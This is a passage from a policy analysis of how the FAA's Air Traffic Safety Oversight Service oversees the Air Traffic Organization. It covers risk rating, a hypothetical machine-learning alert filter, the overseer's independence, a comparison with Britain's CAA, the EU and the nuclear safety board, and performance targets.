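Only approval lets the AOV stop the ATO in advance. Under acceptance, the ATO uses its delegated authority and notifies the AOV afterwards. Under concurrence, the two look for consensus.

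The difference between approval and acceptance seems to depend mostly on how quickly a mistake could hurt someone. A separation standard that is too small can bring two aircraft dangerously close together on its first day in use. A weaker certification requirement causes harm slowly, as newly certified staff start work, so the AOV has time to object. Some changes in the acceptance class also have another check. For example, changes to flight inspection rules need prior approval from the Flight Standards Service, a different FAA office.

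The FAA's manual is unclear about the most important distinction, between approval and acceptance, because it lists measures that reduce a high risk under both. A project manager who read only the acceptance list could conclude that a notice within 30 days was enough. The directive ranks above the manual and lists these measures only under approval, so the stricter reading should apply. An agency copying this design would do better to keep one list, in the delegation itself, and have every manual refer to it.

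The AOV can monitor decisions that it has no power to veto. The ATO must tell the AOV about every planned risk assessment panel, let AOV staff observe, and give the AOV continuous access to the system that tracks hazards. If the AOV objects to a decision the ATO may make on its own, it must use its separate powers to inspect and to order corrections.

### How the ATO rates a hazard

Whether the AOV must approve a safety control depends on how serious the hazard is, and the ATO rates that itself. The FAA's agency-wide risk policy allows a part of the agency to use its own rating method when a change affects no other part. The AOV controls the method because it must approve changes to the ATO's manual, but the ATO applies the method to each case.

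The person or office that wants the change, called the change proponent, first decides whether it could affect safety. If it could affect safety in any complicated way, the proponent convenes a panel and chooses its members with the panel's facilitator. The panel works out the credible effects of each hazard it finds. An effect is credible if it can reasonably be expected within the life of a typical air traffic system, which the FAA takes to be 30 years.

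The panel then rates the severity of each effect. The FAA uses five levels:

| Severity | Meaning | Example in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Little or no effect on the service and no immediate danger | A traffic conflict with no immediate threat of collision |
| Minor | Someone must act but has ample time or distance | Aircraft closer than normal but more than 500 feet apart |
| Major | An accident is possible unless someone acts in time, but never becomes imminent | Aircraft 100 to 500 feet apart |
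| Hazardous | People narrowly avoid an accident, or have one without deaths or substantial damage to the airframe | Aircraft less than 100 feet apart |
| Catastrophic | An accident kills at least one person | A fatal midair collision |

Next the panel estimates how likely each effect is by dividing the expected number of occurrences by the number of operations, flight hours or operating hours exposed to the hazard. If there are no data for this calculation and the change affects a whole domain, such as all airport towers and approach control, the panel can use rough calendar equivalents.

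| Likelihood | Rate per operation or hour | Calendar equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 1,000 or more | At least once a week |
| Probable | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | At least once in three months |
| Remote | From 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | At least once in three years |
| Extremely remote | From 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million | At least once in 30 years |
| Extremely improbable | Less than 1 in a billion | Less than once in 30 years |

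The FAA derived these rates from ten years of aviation data and an engineering standard for aircraft systems. Each pair of ratings has a cell in a matrix that shows whether the risk is high, medium or low.

The ATO may accept a low risk without restriction, though it must still monitor the risk against at least one target. It may also accept a medium risk, preferably after trying to reduce it. It may not accept a high risk in a new system. It must find controls that reduce the risk to medium or low, and the AOV must approve them before the ATO puts them into effect. If no control is good enough, the ATO must change the plan or drop it.

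The rule is less strict for high risks that the ATO discovers in equipment already in use. The ATO's chief operating officer must either accept temporary controls and the remaining risk, or stop the operation. The responsible unit then works on a permanent fix, and the AOV must approve its controls. This is sensible because switching off a working radar can be more dangerous than running it with a known fault.

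Whether the ATO needs the AOV's approval depends on the *initial* risk, meaning the risk before the ATO adds any new controls. So the ATO cannot avoid needing approval by designing strong controls and then rating only the risk that remains. It may count existing protections that have proved effective, which leaves room for judgement, as does an exception for the rarest fatal accidents.

A catastrophic effect that is extremely improbable normally counts as a medium risk. It counts as high if it comes from a single point failure, in which one element brings down the whole system and nothing compensates for it, or a common cause failure, in which one fault disables several parts at once. The FAA's example of a common cause failure is a pair of redundant computers running the same software. The primary and backup systems at NATS both failed this way in August 2023.

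### The alert filter, rated twice

The hypothetical tower's learned filter shows how much can depend on this exception. The filter hides about 1.2 real conflict alerts a year. If the tower handles 200,000 takeoffs and landings a year, the filter hides about 6 real alerts per million operations. Most of these conflicts will end harmlessly because a controller or a pilot notices the other aircraft anyway. If the panel estimates that one hidden alert in 10,000 leads to a fatal collision, the rate is 6 fatal collisions per 10 billion operations. The likelihood is then extremely improbable and the severity catastrophic, so the risk is medium unless the cause is a single point or common cause failure.

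Suppose first that the panel decides the filter is a single point of failure. It is the only link between the alert system and the controller, and no other equipment restores an alert it has hidden. The risk is high. The developers propose two controls: the filter may never hide an alert if the projected distance is under 500 feet, and it must dim other alerts instead of removing them. The ATO's safety service reviews the proposal and sends it to the AOV. The filter stays off until the AOV approves.

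Suppose a second panel looks at the same filter and the same numbers. Its members point out that controllers can see much of the traffic from the tower windows and that airliners carry their own collision warning equipment. They decide that these protections compensate for a hidden alert, so they don't classify it as a single point failure and they rate the risk as medium. The responsible ATO managers sign for the risk and for a monitoring plan, and the tower switches the filter on. The AOV knew about the panel and can read its findings, but nobody had to ask for its consent. The ATO can also decide on its own whether to include the 500-foot rule.

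The second panel has grounds for its judgment, since aviation accidents usually need several protections to fail together and the FAA tells panels to take existing protections into account. But these protections may not be independent of the filter. Controllers who trust a quieter screen may look out of the window less often, and the filter would then weaken the protection meant to compensate for its mistakes. Nobody can know whether this will happen until controllers have worked with the filter for some time.

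The estimate of one in 10,000 is even weaker. At 1.2 hidden alerts a year, the tower would need more than 8,000 years to collect 10,000 of them. If the panel had guessed one in 1,000, the collision would have been extremely remote instead of extremely improbable, and the filter would no longer have qualified for the exception that made it a medium risk. A bolder panel could have left the collision out, reasoning that one accident in about 8,300 years is not credible within a 30-year life. The worst remaining effect might then have been a close call.

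In each case the ATO's own rating decides whether the AOV must approve the controls. This is hard to avoid completely, because somebody has to rate a change before anybody knows how risky it is, and an overseer that rated every change would need about as many staff as the operator. Britain's regulator audited well under half of NATS's changes in 2023. It is more realistic to identify the changes for which the operator's rating is least reliable and require prior approval for those, whatever the rating.

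### Drafting triggers that do not depend on the rating

Four kinds of decision should have such a trigger when the system uses machine learning. Each trigger adds delay. In the US case the delay is hard to estimate because the directive sets no deadline for the AOV's approvals, so a government copying the design should set one.

The ATO does not always have to justify skipping a risk assessment. Under the FAA's manual, a change that does not affect the safety of the service does not count as a change to the airspace system and needs no paperwork. If a change does count but the proponent sees no way for it to add risk, a short document is enough. For a local change, a manager one level above the facility's manager signs it. No panel meets, so the AOV gets no notice of one, although it can find the document if it looks.

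The filter should not get through this way, because the manual lists new air traffic systems and new functions in alerting systems among the changes that commonly need a panel. But staff at a tower that already had the filter might treat a new threshold as an ordinary display setting. The delegation could close this gap with a notice period: "The operator must send the overseer any decision that a change to a listed safety-critical system needs no risk assessment, and may proceed if the overseer does not object within ten working days." This would add two weeks to every such change, including trivial ones. A short list of systems would limit the delays and the overseer's reading.

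**Splitting a large change.** The manual treats a change as local if it affects no more than three facilities in one region and meets none of the criteria for a national change. Suppose the ATO eventually wants the filter in 500 similar towers. The panel's figures imply a fatal collision about every 17 years across those towers, well within the 30-year test. But if each tower were assessed locally, every assessment could leave out the collision as not credible. A collision every 17 years is extremely remote on the calendar scale, but the rate per operation still makes it extremely improbable, so the choice of scale could change the risk level.

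The manual tells staff to set the scope wide enough to capture the combined risk, and it classes a change for nationwide use as national. These rules are effective against deliberately splitting a large change into small ones, but less effective if the first tower really is an experiment and the next 499 follow one at a time because the experiment went well.

A change can also be split over time. Once the ATO has verified a change in service, the new state becomes the baseline for all later changes. If the tower lets the filter hide 1 percent of real alerts, then 2 percent, then 3, each step looks small compared with the one before.

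A better clause would require the operator to compare each change with the last version the overseer approved, and to count all installations of the same software as one change. Other towers would then have to wait for a national assessment, which could take months. To avoid delaying useful experiments, the clause could allow a trial with a fixed end date at up to three towers.

Developers often describe a tool as advisory because a person still makes the decision, as the FAA does with its planning tool SMART. The label can lower a tool's rating, but it does not exempt the tool from assessment. The manual lists advisory systems and decision support tools among those whose new functions commonly need a panel. In the FAA's examples, the loss of alerts is a major effect, while false alarms are a nuisance with minimal or no effect on safety. The filter can reduce nuisance alarms, but it can also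 suppress an alert and hide a conflict from the controller, who then cannot make a decision about it. A panel will start from the milder example if it focuses on the first effect, and from the more serious one if it focuses on the second.

The remedy is to define the trigger by function: "The operator must obtain prior approval for any software that can hide, delay, rank or alter safety information that a controller would otherwise receive." This clause would apply whatever the vendor calls the product. It would also cover many harmless features, such as a new way of sorting a list of departures, and these would wait in the same queue as the filter. The overseer could shorten the queue by publishing exemptions for functions it has already reviewed and found harmless.

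The existing rules fit a learned system worst when its vendor updates it. The ATO needs no new assessment for a national engineering modification if the system's approved requirements stay the same and an earlier safety document covers the modification's implications. That is reasonable for specified software, whose requirements describe most of what it does. But the filter might only be required to hide at least 90 percent of false alerts and no more than 1 percent of real ones. A retrained version could meet both requirements and still hide different real alerts, such as nearly all those involving helicopters. If the earlier safety document mentioned periodic retraining, the ATO could argue that the retrained version needed no new assessment.

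A simple trigger would require approval for every retraining and for every change to the training data or the threshold. If the vendor retrains the filter every three months and the overseer takes two months to decide, the newest version would be awaiting approval two thirds of the time. If the vendor had retrained the filter to correct for drift, the tower would keep using the drifted version for those two months.

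Approving a range of changes in advance would be faster. The overseer would approve a fixed set of tests once, with separate limits for each kind of traffic, so that a version that failed on helicopters could not pass because of a good average. The operator could put a retrained version into service at once if it stayed within every limit, and would notify the overseer within 30 days, as under acceptance. Any other version would need prior approval. This would move most of the delay to the beginning, when the overseer has to decide what the tests must show. It would also work only if the vendor cannot train the filter on the test cases.

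Urgent repairs need a quicker route, and the FAA already allows emergency modifications, including software patches, before a formal assessment. The ATO's safety service must receive a memorandum within two days, the assessment must follow within 30 days, and the service informs the AOV. For the filter, the quickest repair would usually be to turn it off, because the original conflict alert still works underneath. But the manual lists deactivating a system among the changes that commonly need a panel, so the original approval should state that a tower supervisor may switch the filter off at any time without asking anyone. It should also require controllers to practise working without the filter, since switching it off would bring back all the false alerts.

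## Setting up the separate overseer

Every rule that sends a decision to the overseer relies on the overseer being able to refuse. To reject the alert filter, for example, the AOV would need to see the ATO's test results, employ people who can judge them, and have a superior who backs those people when the ATO complains. Much of this depends on where the government places the overseer and which powers it gives it in writing.

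### How far the overseer sits from the operator

The AOV is in the same agency as the ATO, but in a different branch. The idea is older than either body. In 1997 a national commission on civil aviation recommended that a separate part of the FAA oversee the safety of the air traffic service, according to the 2020 version of the FAA's oversight directive. An overseer inside the agency is cheap to set up, and its staff already know the equipment and the people. The drawback is that the FAA Administrator is responsible for both delays and safety, and settles any dispute between the two bodies.

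Britain separated the regulator from the operator more fully. Its regulator, the CAA, is a public corporation outside the transport department and pays for most of its work with charges on the industry. NATS, the operator, belonged to the CAA until the government sold part of the company in 2001. Now the CAA certifies NATS, can restrict or withdraw the certificate, and can fine the company for breaking its licence.

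The European Union requires each member state to name a national supervisory authority for air traffic control. The original 2004 rule required this authority to be independent of the operator, but allowed both to be part of one organization if their functions were separated. In France, the operator and the supervisor are two directorates of the same civil aviation administration. In Germany, a separate federal office supervises a state-owned operator. A European supervisory authority may therefore be no more separate from the operator than the AOV is.

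The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is more separate from the agency it oversees but has less power. It oversees the US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency inside the department. The department regulates nuclear safety at these sites itself, and Congress created the board in 1988 as an outside check. The board cannot halt work at a plant, but its five members can hold hearings, summon witnesses, station staff at the plants and send recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who must publicly accept or reject each one. If the danger is imminent or severe, the recommendation also goes to the President.

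An overseer that can only make recommendations has little influence if the operator decides what it may see. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to sites and information. The board objected but could not overrule the order. In December 2019 Congress changed the law to guarantee the board prompt access.

| | AOV | CAA | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board |
|---|---|---|---|
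| Place in government | Another branch of the operator's agency | Separate public corporation | Independent agency outside the operator's department |
| Can order the operator to stop something | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can fine the operator | Its directive lists no fines | Yes | No |
| Last word in a dispute | FAA Administrator | The CAA, subject to appeal | Secretary of Energy, or the President if the danger is severe |

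The AOV has stronger formal powers than the nuclear board, but the FAA Administrator can overrule it without explaining the decision to anyone outside the agency. The Secretary of Energy, by contrast, can reject the board's advice only in public. A government could combine these protections by giving an overseer the power to issue orders and requiring the minister to publish the reasons for overruling an order.

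### What the AOV can do

Under the FAA's directive, the ATO must give the AOV open access to its data on operational occurrences, such as equipment failures and aircraft that came too close to each other, and to any other record the AOV considers necessary. The ATO may not withhold a record because it thinks the record is irrelevant. It must also announce its planned inspections, audits and risk panels, and AOV staff may attend all of them as observers.

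Observers can't vote on a risk panel, but they can learn how it reached its rating. At the second panel on the alert filter, an observer would have heard members count the view from the tower windows as a protection against hidden alerts. The AOV could then have made a written demand for the ATO's evidence that controllers would keep looking out of those windows.

When the AOV finds a significant unsafe condition, it normally issues a safety warning notice first. If the ATO does not correct the problem, the AOV issues a safety directive, which can require the ATO to make a change, alter a practice or stop a procedure. In an emergency, the AOV can skip the warning.

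Most violations are less urgent. For these, the AOV can demand a corrective action plan with a schedule and milestones. Once the AOV has reviewed and accepted the plan, the ATO must report its progress until the AOV agrees that the issue is closed. An issue can be closed only if the ATO complies again, the FAA has changed the requirement, or the ATO has formally accepted the risk of not complying.

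It is odd that a violation can end with the ATO accepting the risk, because the ATO may accept medium and low risks on its own authority. Read literally, the directive requires the AOV to agree only that the ATO has accepted the risk, not that the risk is acceptable. A government copying the design could close this gap by adding a rule: "The operator may not resolve a violation by accepting its risk unless the overseer agrees that the risk is acceptable."

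The AOV also runs the programme that credentials controllers, technicians and other safety staff. This gives it much more direct influence over the technician who certifies a radar than over the executive who delays replacing it.

### Which penalties are missing

The directive's list of enforcement actions is open-ended, but it includes no fines. The ATO also has no operating certificate for the AOV to suspend, whereas the FAA can suspend an airline's. The lack of a certificate matters less than it might seem, because a threat to close down a monopoly is hardly credible, whoever owns it. Withdrawing NATS's certificate would ground Britain's air traffic, since no other company could take over the next morning.

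Fining a public operator is possible but awkward. A fine on the ATO would take nothing from the managers responsible. It would move money from the air traffic budget to the Treasury, and Congress would then have to replace the money or accept worse service.

James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal argued in their 1977 essay *Can the Government Regulate Itself?* that a government agency can change the behaviour of a private company more easily than that of another agency. A company has to comply or fight in court, but a public agency has its own legal mandate and political allies, so a dispute between two agencies tends to end in bargaining.

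*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) tested a similar idea on US environmental law by comparing public and private facilities that provide much the same service under the same rules. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), the data covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

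Public power plants and hospitals were on average 9 percent more likely than private ones to be out of compliance, and 20 percent more likely to have committed a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations than private ones and were 29 percent more likely to commit monitoring violations. A monitoring violation is a failure to test the water or report the results as the law requires. Regulators were also less likely to penalize public facilities for violations.

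Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern politically. To comply, a public body may have to raise rates or taxes, which voters resent. It can also bypass the regulator and appeal to politicians, and punishing a fellow agency hurts the regulator politically.

The study is observational, so public facilities may differ from private ones in ways the comparison missed, such as having older equipment. *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, a study of water pollution by the economists Earnhart and Jacobson, gives a less gloomy picture. Its results imply that forces beyond managers' control affect violations at publicly owned sewage works, but also suggest that managers may respond more strongly to regulators because of motives other than money.

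Still, the political explanation fits the ATO well. A city water utility that wants relief from a regulator has to find a sympathetic politician, whereas the ATO's chief operating officer can take a complaint to the Administrator, who is also the AOV's superior. Monitoring is the duty on which public water utilities fell furthest behind private ones. That gap is also relevant to a learned system, because somebody has to look for the alerts that the filter hid.

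The AOV can still put pressure on the ATO's managers by withholding approval of something they want. A law requiring the overseer to publish every safety directive and every overdue corrective plan could add to that pressure. But managers might then disclose fewer problems voluntarily, and the AOV has a policy to encourage such disclosures. Publishing only overdue plans would reduce this effect, because a manager who reported a problem and fixed it on time would avoid publicity.

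### The direct line to the Administrator

After several serious incidents in early 2023, including near collisions on runways, the FAA asked six outside experts to examine the safety of the airspace system. Michael Huerta, a former FAA Administrator, led the team. The other members included David Grizzle, a former head of the ATO, and Robert Sumwalt, a former chairman of the NTSB.

The NAS Safety Review Team's *Discussion and Recommendations To Address Risk in the National Airspace System* (2023) described an imbalance between the Air Traffic Organization (ATO) and the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service (AOV). The ATO's chief operating officer reported directly to the Administrator, while the AOV's director was one level lower and reported to the associate administrator for aviation safety. Parts of the FAA also interpreted the oversight directive differently, and their disagreements delayed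 oversight. The ATO had invited the AOV to take part in reviews and audits, but the AOV needed the ATO's agreement to gather information.

The team nevertheless judged that the reporting structure complied with ICAO's guidance on separation. That judgment is generous, because ICAO asks the regulator to act effectively and independently, and an overseer is not very effective or independent if it needs the operator's agreement to collect evidence.

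The team recommended that the AOV's director report to both the associate administrator and the Administrator. It compared this to airlines, which often connect their safety staff directly to a committee of the board. Some safety problems need money that only the Administrator can allocate, and some are serious enough that only the Administrator should decide how to handle them. The team wanted to keep the AOV inside the aviation safety branch so that it would follow the same practices as the FAA's other overseers.

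The FAA acted within a month. On 5 December 2023, Mike Whitaker, then the Administrator, signed a memorandum giving the AOV's director a direct line to him. The FAA (2023) announced the change eight days later, then added it to its oversight directive in April 2024 and its organization directive that November. The oversight directive's open-access clause also addresses the team's complaint about information.

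The direct line let the AOV raise concerns at the level where the ATO already could, but it did not remove the conflict of interest at the top. The directive defines independent oversight as free from the influence of the organization being overseen, here the ATO. That definition does not protect the AOV from an Administrator under pressure to reduce delays.

### The 2026 reorganization

In January 2026 the FAA announced the largest reorganization in its history. The announcement listed nine main offices but did not mention the AOV (FAA, 2026). The Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Organization, which succeeds the aviation safety branch, is to continue that branch's oversight work, so the AOV presumably belongs there.

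According to AIN's *FAA Reorg Creates SMS, AAM Units, Streamlines Activities* (2026), the new oversight organization answers to the deputy administrator, while the ATO answers to the Administrator. The operator and its overseer now have different immediate superiors, which brings the FAA slightly closer to ICAO's rule. But the deputy works for the Administrator, and the AOV's ordinary route to the Administrator has become longer. A complaint from the AOV would pass through the head of the oversight organization and then the deputy, while the ATO's chief operating officer can go to the Administrator directly.

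The AOV's position therefore depends on whether it still has its direct line to the Administrator. It seems to, at least formally. The 2024 directive that contains this line appears to be still in force, and an FAA organization chart from April 2026 shows the AOV in its old place under the associate administrator for aviation safety, with an acting director.

The AOV clearly gained independence in 2023 and 2024. The reorganization has changed little if the AOV's director still uses the direct line to the Administrator, but if the director no longer does, the AOV is further from the Administrator than it was before the 2023 review. Its independence is fragile either way, because it depends on an Administrator's directive, which a later Administrator can withdraw. Congress could make it more secure by writing the reporting line into law.

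The reorganization also created a central office to run a single safety management system (SMS) for the whole FAA, taking over work that five branches used to do separately. Bryan Bedford, the current Administrator, told an aviation club in Washington that every line of business had its own safety staff, who were experts in their own fields but did not share data. If the new office gets them to share it, the AOV may be able to see patterns that no single branch could.

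The new SMS office could create confusion over who sets the rules. Under the 2024 directive, the AOV sets the requirements for the ATO's SMS and must approve changes to it. The new office reports to the Administrator, as the ATO does. If it writes one system for everyone, the AOV might have to approve rules from an office that reports to someone more senior than the AOV does, or might lose its say over them. The FAA has added to the confusion by calling the new body a "safety oversight office", though its main job is to manage safety across the agency, not to check the operator from outside. The FAA could settle the matter by stating that the AOV must still approve any part of the common system that the ATO uses.

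### Investigators and auditors outside the FAA

The NTSB, the inspector general and the GAO can review both the ATO and the AOV, but they cannot give orders to either. Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each NTSB recommendation within 90 days, but the Secretary may refuse to carry it out.

Recommendations can take effect quickly when an accident is recent. After the collision near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation on 11 March to restrict a helicopter route beside the airport. Three days later, the FAA removed the stretch beside the airport from its charts.

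Other recommendations have waited for years. After two sightseeing planes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require air tour aircraft in busy areas to carry equipment that warns pilots of nearby traffic. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress by the NTSB's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), says the FAA replied in November 2024 that it would not pursue additional requirements. After the Washington collision, a senior ATO official said at an NTSB hearing that the FAA supported a much wider requirement.

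The government may accept a recommendation and still do little about it. In a 2021 study of helicopter noise around Washington, the GAO advised the FAA to set up a way to exchange information with helicopter operators, and the Department of Transportation agreed. But Homendy reported that at the time of the collision the airport still had no formal process for the FAA and the operators to share information about helicopter traffic and possible conflicts.

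Outside investigators also depend on the FAA for evidence. The FAA repeatedly failed to give the NTSB information it had requested, sometimes after agreeing to provide it. The NTSB also has only limited access to a large programme that pools safety data from airlines and the FAA. Under a 2012 agreement, it may request data only about specific US airline accidents, and the programme's board must approve each request and any publication, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Airlines contribute voluntarily and might stop if investigators could freely publish their data, so the limits help keep them in the programme. But the limits also prevent the NTSB from searching the data for signs of future accidents.

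How reviewers get their information can change what they find. The 2023 review team attended briefings arranged by FAA staff, visited several facilities, and concluded that the ATO had a robust SMS and a culture in which employees felt free to report problems. Just over two years later, the NTSB, which had interviewed staff after a fatal accident, concluded that the ATO's managers had eroded its safety culture. Some people talked to the NTSB's investigators only because they had retired or were about to. The review team may have been right about other places, since the NTSB's evidence came largely from one airport, and controllers there also said they were comfortable using the voluntary reporting system. But a reviewer who relies on the agency to arrange interviews is unlikely to meet the people who are afraid to speak.

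The NTSB has asked the inspector general to audit the ATO's safety management and data sharing at all air traffic facilities and to publish the results. It also asked the Secretary of Transportation to convene an independent panel on the ATO's safety culture. The AOV, which is part of the FAA, already checks the ATO's safety management system, so the NTSB apparently did not want to leave that job to the FAA alone.

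If such recommendations were binding, investigators would later have to investigate accidents that their own orders had contributed to, and they would have to weigh costs that they now leave to the FAA. A government could instead make the recommendations harder to ignore by requiring the operator to answer publicly, with reasons and a completion date, and by having the overseer check whether the operator did what it promised.

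### What an overseer of learned systems needs in addition

The AOV's powers suit a system whose behaviour is specified in writing, because AOV staff can compare a procedure with a standard, or a maintenance log with a schedule. If they asked for every record about the alert filter, they would get the ATO's test results and the vendor's documents. They could check that the ATO had followed its own process, but they would still have to rely on the ATO's account of how often the filter hides a real conflict.

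To check for themselves, they need **their own test data**. Suppose the AOV wants to be 95 percent confident that the filter hides fewer than 1 percent of real alerts. It could run the filter on about 300 recorded real alerts and pass it only if it hid none of them, because a filter that hides exactly 1 percent would pass only one time in 20. The hypothetical tower produces 120 real alerts a year, so collecting 300 would take two and a half years. If only a tenth of them involve helicopters, collecting enough for a separate helicopter test would take 25 years, or six months with recordings from 50 similar towers. Even a filter that hides only one real alert in 200, half the limit, would fail this test more than three times out of four. A fairer test would allow a few mistakes and need more recordings.

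The AOV also needs its own reviewers to decide which recorded alerts were real. Suppose the ATO's reviewers have become used to helicopters passing close to airliners and mark most of those alerts as false. A filter trained on their labels will learn to hide them. If the same reviewers also label the test recordings, the filter will get an excellent score, because the test repeats the error in the training data. Only somebody who judges the recordings independently would notice the error.

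The test recordings must stay secret from the vendor, or the next version may do well only because its developers trained it on them. Secrecy makes it harder to explain a refusal, but the AOV could tell the ATO that the filter fails on helicopters at night without handing over the recordings. It could also replace part of the collection every year. The vendor may reasonably object that it cannot challenge a test it has not seen, so an independent expert could examine disputed recordings in confidence.

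The AOV also needs access to the model. The directive gives it access to the ATO's records, but the vendor may hold the trained model, its earlier versions and the training data. The ATO should therefore write the AOV's rights into the vendor contract along with its own: "The overseer may run, test and keep a copy of every version of the software, and inspect its training data, without the operator's consent." The phrase "without the operator's consent" is there because of what the review team found in 2023.

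With a copy of the model, AOV staff could change one thing at a time. They could take a real conflict between two airliners, turn one into a helicopter on the same path, and see whether the filter still shows the alert. They could also compare a retrained version with the previous one on the same recordings. A vendor worried about trade secrets could provide the model on a locked computer in the AOV's offices, and most of these tests would still be possible. Outside auditors need similar access. The GAO, which has received a request to audit the FAA's planning tool SMART, could learn a lot from the FAA's documents about how the agency bought and managed the tool, but much less about how often SMART is wrong.

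The power to stop a system also needs adjusting. The AOV can issue a safety directive only for a significant unsafe condition, but a filter that drifts over two years from hiding 1 percent of real alerts to hiding 3 percent may never cause an obvious emergency. When the AOV approves the filter, it could set a limit on the share of real alerts hidden and reserve the right to suspend the filter if the ATO's measurements or its own exceed that limit. This would avoid an argument about what counts as significant.

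The overseer needs **staff who do not depend on the operator or the vendor**. People move easily between the AOV and the ATO. Nick Fuller was the ATO's deputy vice president for safety and technical training before he became the AOV's director in 2023, and by April 2026 he was back at the ATO as acting deputy chief operating officer. There is no sign that he favoured the ATO while he oversaw it, and someone who has worked on the operator's safety knows where to look for problems. But an official who may want to return to the operator has a reason not to antagonize it. US law on changing jobs mostly covers officials who leave for private employers, so it does little to restrict moves within the FAA.

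A complete ban on staff moving between the ATO and AOV would probably do more harm than good, because few people outside the ATO understand air traffic control well enough to oversee it. The FAA could instead bar AOV staff from reviewing systems they worked on at the ATO, and make senior officials wait two years before returning to the ATO.

Machine learning specialists are even harder to find, and the vendor will usually offer to lend some. Its engineers can explain how the filter works, but they should not design the AOV's tests or interpret the results. The AOV could hire its own specialists if it paid enough, but a small office might have work for only two or three and would lose much of its expertise whenever one resigned. A team shared with the railway and medical device regulators could be larger and more stable. The AOV would still need former controllers to work with that team, because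 a machine learning specialist may not know which of two similar recordings shows a real conflict.

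## Setting performance targets

Good test data lets an overseer catch a bad version of the alert filter. But the ATO's managers decide every week how to split their staff's hours between reviewing recordings and moving traffic, and that choice depends a good deal on what their superiors measure.

### The annual performance agreement

Executive Order 13180, which the White House released as *Air Traffic Performance-Based Organization* (2000), requires the ATO's chief operating officer to make an annual performance agreement with the FAA Administrator. The agreement must set measurable goals for the organization and the officer, with specific targets and a plan for reaching them. The Administrator judges the results, and the officer can earn a bonus for a good year. The order also directs the ATO to give its managers "strong incentives" to achieve results, so the targets affect decisions at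 lower levels too.

The order asks for a strategic plan covering safety, efficiency and productivity, but does not rank these goals. The statute on the chief operating officer listed the same three words together, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Changes to the COO in the Shuster Manager's Amendment* (2023). The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) warned from the start, in *White House to order an ATC performance-based organization*, that performance standards could pressure controllers to cut safety margins to meet their targets. AOPA was not a neutral critic, because it also suspected the order of preparing the way for user fees, which its members would have had to pay.

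The U.S. Congress (2024) made the agreement more specific in that year's FAA Reauthorization Act. The chief operating officer is now responsible for the system's state of good repair and for "continuous improvement" of both safety and efficiency. An annual report must include the agreement and an assessment of the chief operating officer against the previous year's goals, which should make it easier for outsiders to see whether the targets were demanding. But the act removed a duty to consult a committee on air traffic services about the agreement. The Administrator and the chief operating officer can now settle the agreement between themselves, and neither the order nor the act gives the AOV a role in it.

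### What the published targets reward

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *FY 2026 Annual Performance Plan* (2025) lists the FAA's public targets for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. These are the department's goals rather than the terms of the executive's agreement, but they show what the FAA has promised.

| Measure | Result, fiscal 2024 | Target, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline deaths per 100 million people on board | 0.0 | 4.4 or fewer |
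| Fatal accidents in general aviation (mostly private flying) per 100,000 flight hours | 0.68 | 0.91 or fewer |
| Runway risk index for commercial flights, per million operations | 0.08 | 0.38 or lower |
| Runway risk index for other flights, per million operations | 0.58 | 1.39 or lower |
| On-time arrivals at the 30 core airports | 90.6% | 88% or more |
| New controllers trained | 1,576 | 1,900 or more |

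The plan gives the first measure as deaths "per million", which must be a mistake, because a rate of 4.4 per million would allow thousands of deaths a year.

The ATO leads on only some of these. In the FAA's goals for fiscal 2012, the aviation safety branch led on the two fatality rates. The ATO led on airport capacity, equipment availability, on-time arrivals and serious runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be.

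Most of the 2026 targets are easy to meet. The runway risk index for commercial flights could rise to more than four times its 2024 level without missing the target. Some slack is reasonable because an index of rare events varies from year to year, and a target set at the best year's result would be missed by chance. But a manager learns very little from a target that would still be met if the index quadrupled. Of the six goals in the table, only the one for training controllers requires the FAA to do better than in 2024.

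The details of a measure also matter. A flight counts as on time if it arrives within 15 minutes of the time in its latest flight plan, and the calculation leaves out delays that airlines attribute to extreme weather, security or their own actions. Leaving them out is fair to the ATO, which controls none of these causes. But the on-time rate covers only completed flights, so the more than 18,000 flights that airlines cancelled after the ground stop in November 2026 do not lower it.

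The European Union sets five-year targets for safety, delay, cost and the directness of routes. The current period runs from 2025 to 2029, and *SES Performance and Charging Scheme*, by the Performance Review Board of the Single European Sky, lists the Union-wide targets. Average delay from congested airspace along the route must fall from 0.9 to 0.5 minutes per flight, and the unit cost of the service must fall by 1.2 percent a year. Aircraft may fly at most 2.80 percent further than the shortest route in 2025 and 2.66 percent in 2029.

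For safety, the scheme grades how well each operator manages safety rather than counting accidents or close calls. In its proposal for the targets, the Performance Review Board of the Single European Sky (2023) explained that the grades run from A to D, with D the best. By the end of 2029, every operator must reach D for managing risks and C in four other areas, including safety culture.

In a European Commission decision (2025), the delay target for Austro Control, the state-owned company that runs Austria's air traffic control, falls from 0.28 minutes per flight in 2025 to 0.16 in 2028. Its targets for safety assurance, safety promotion and safety culture stay at level B until 2028 and rise to C only in 2029. This is within the rules because the Union-wide safety levels apply only to the final year, as the European Commission noted when it assessed Romania's plan. But an Austrian manager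 choosing in 2026 between a safety project and a project to reduce delays would face a tighter delay target the next year and no change in these three safety targets until 2029. A government can avoid this by setting higher safety targets earlier. Romania's targets (European Commission, 2025) put safety promotion and safety culture at C from the first year.

Neither scheme specifies how much safety effort a minute of delay is worth, so the operator's managers have to decide. The US plan also has no cost target for air traffic control.

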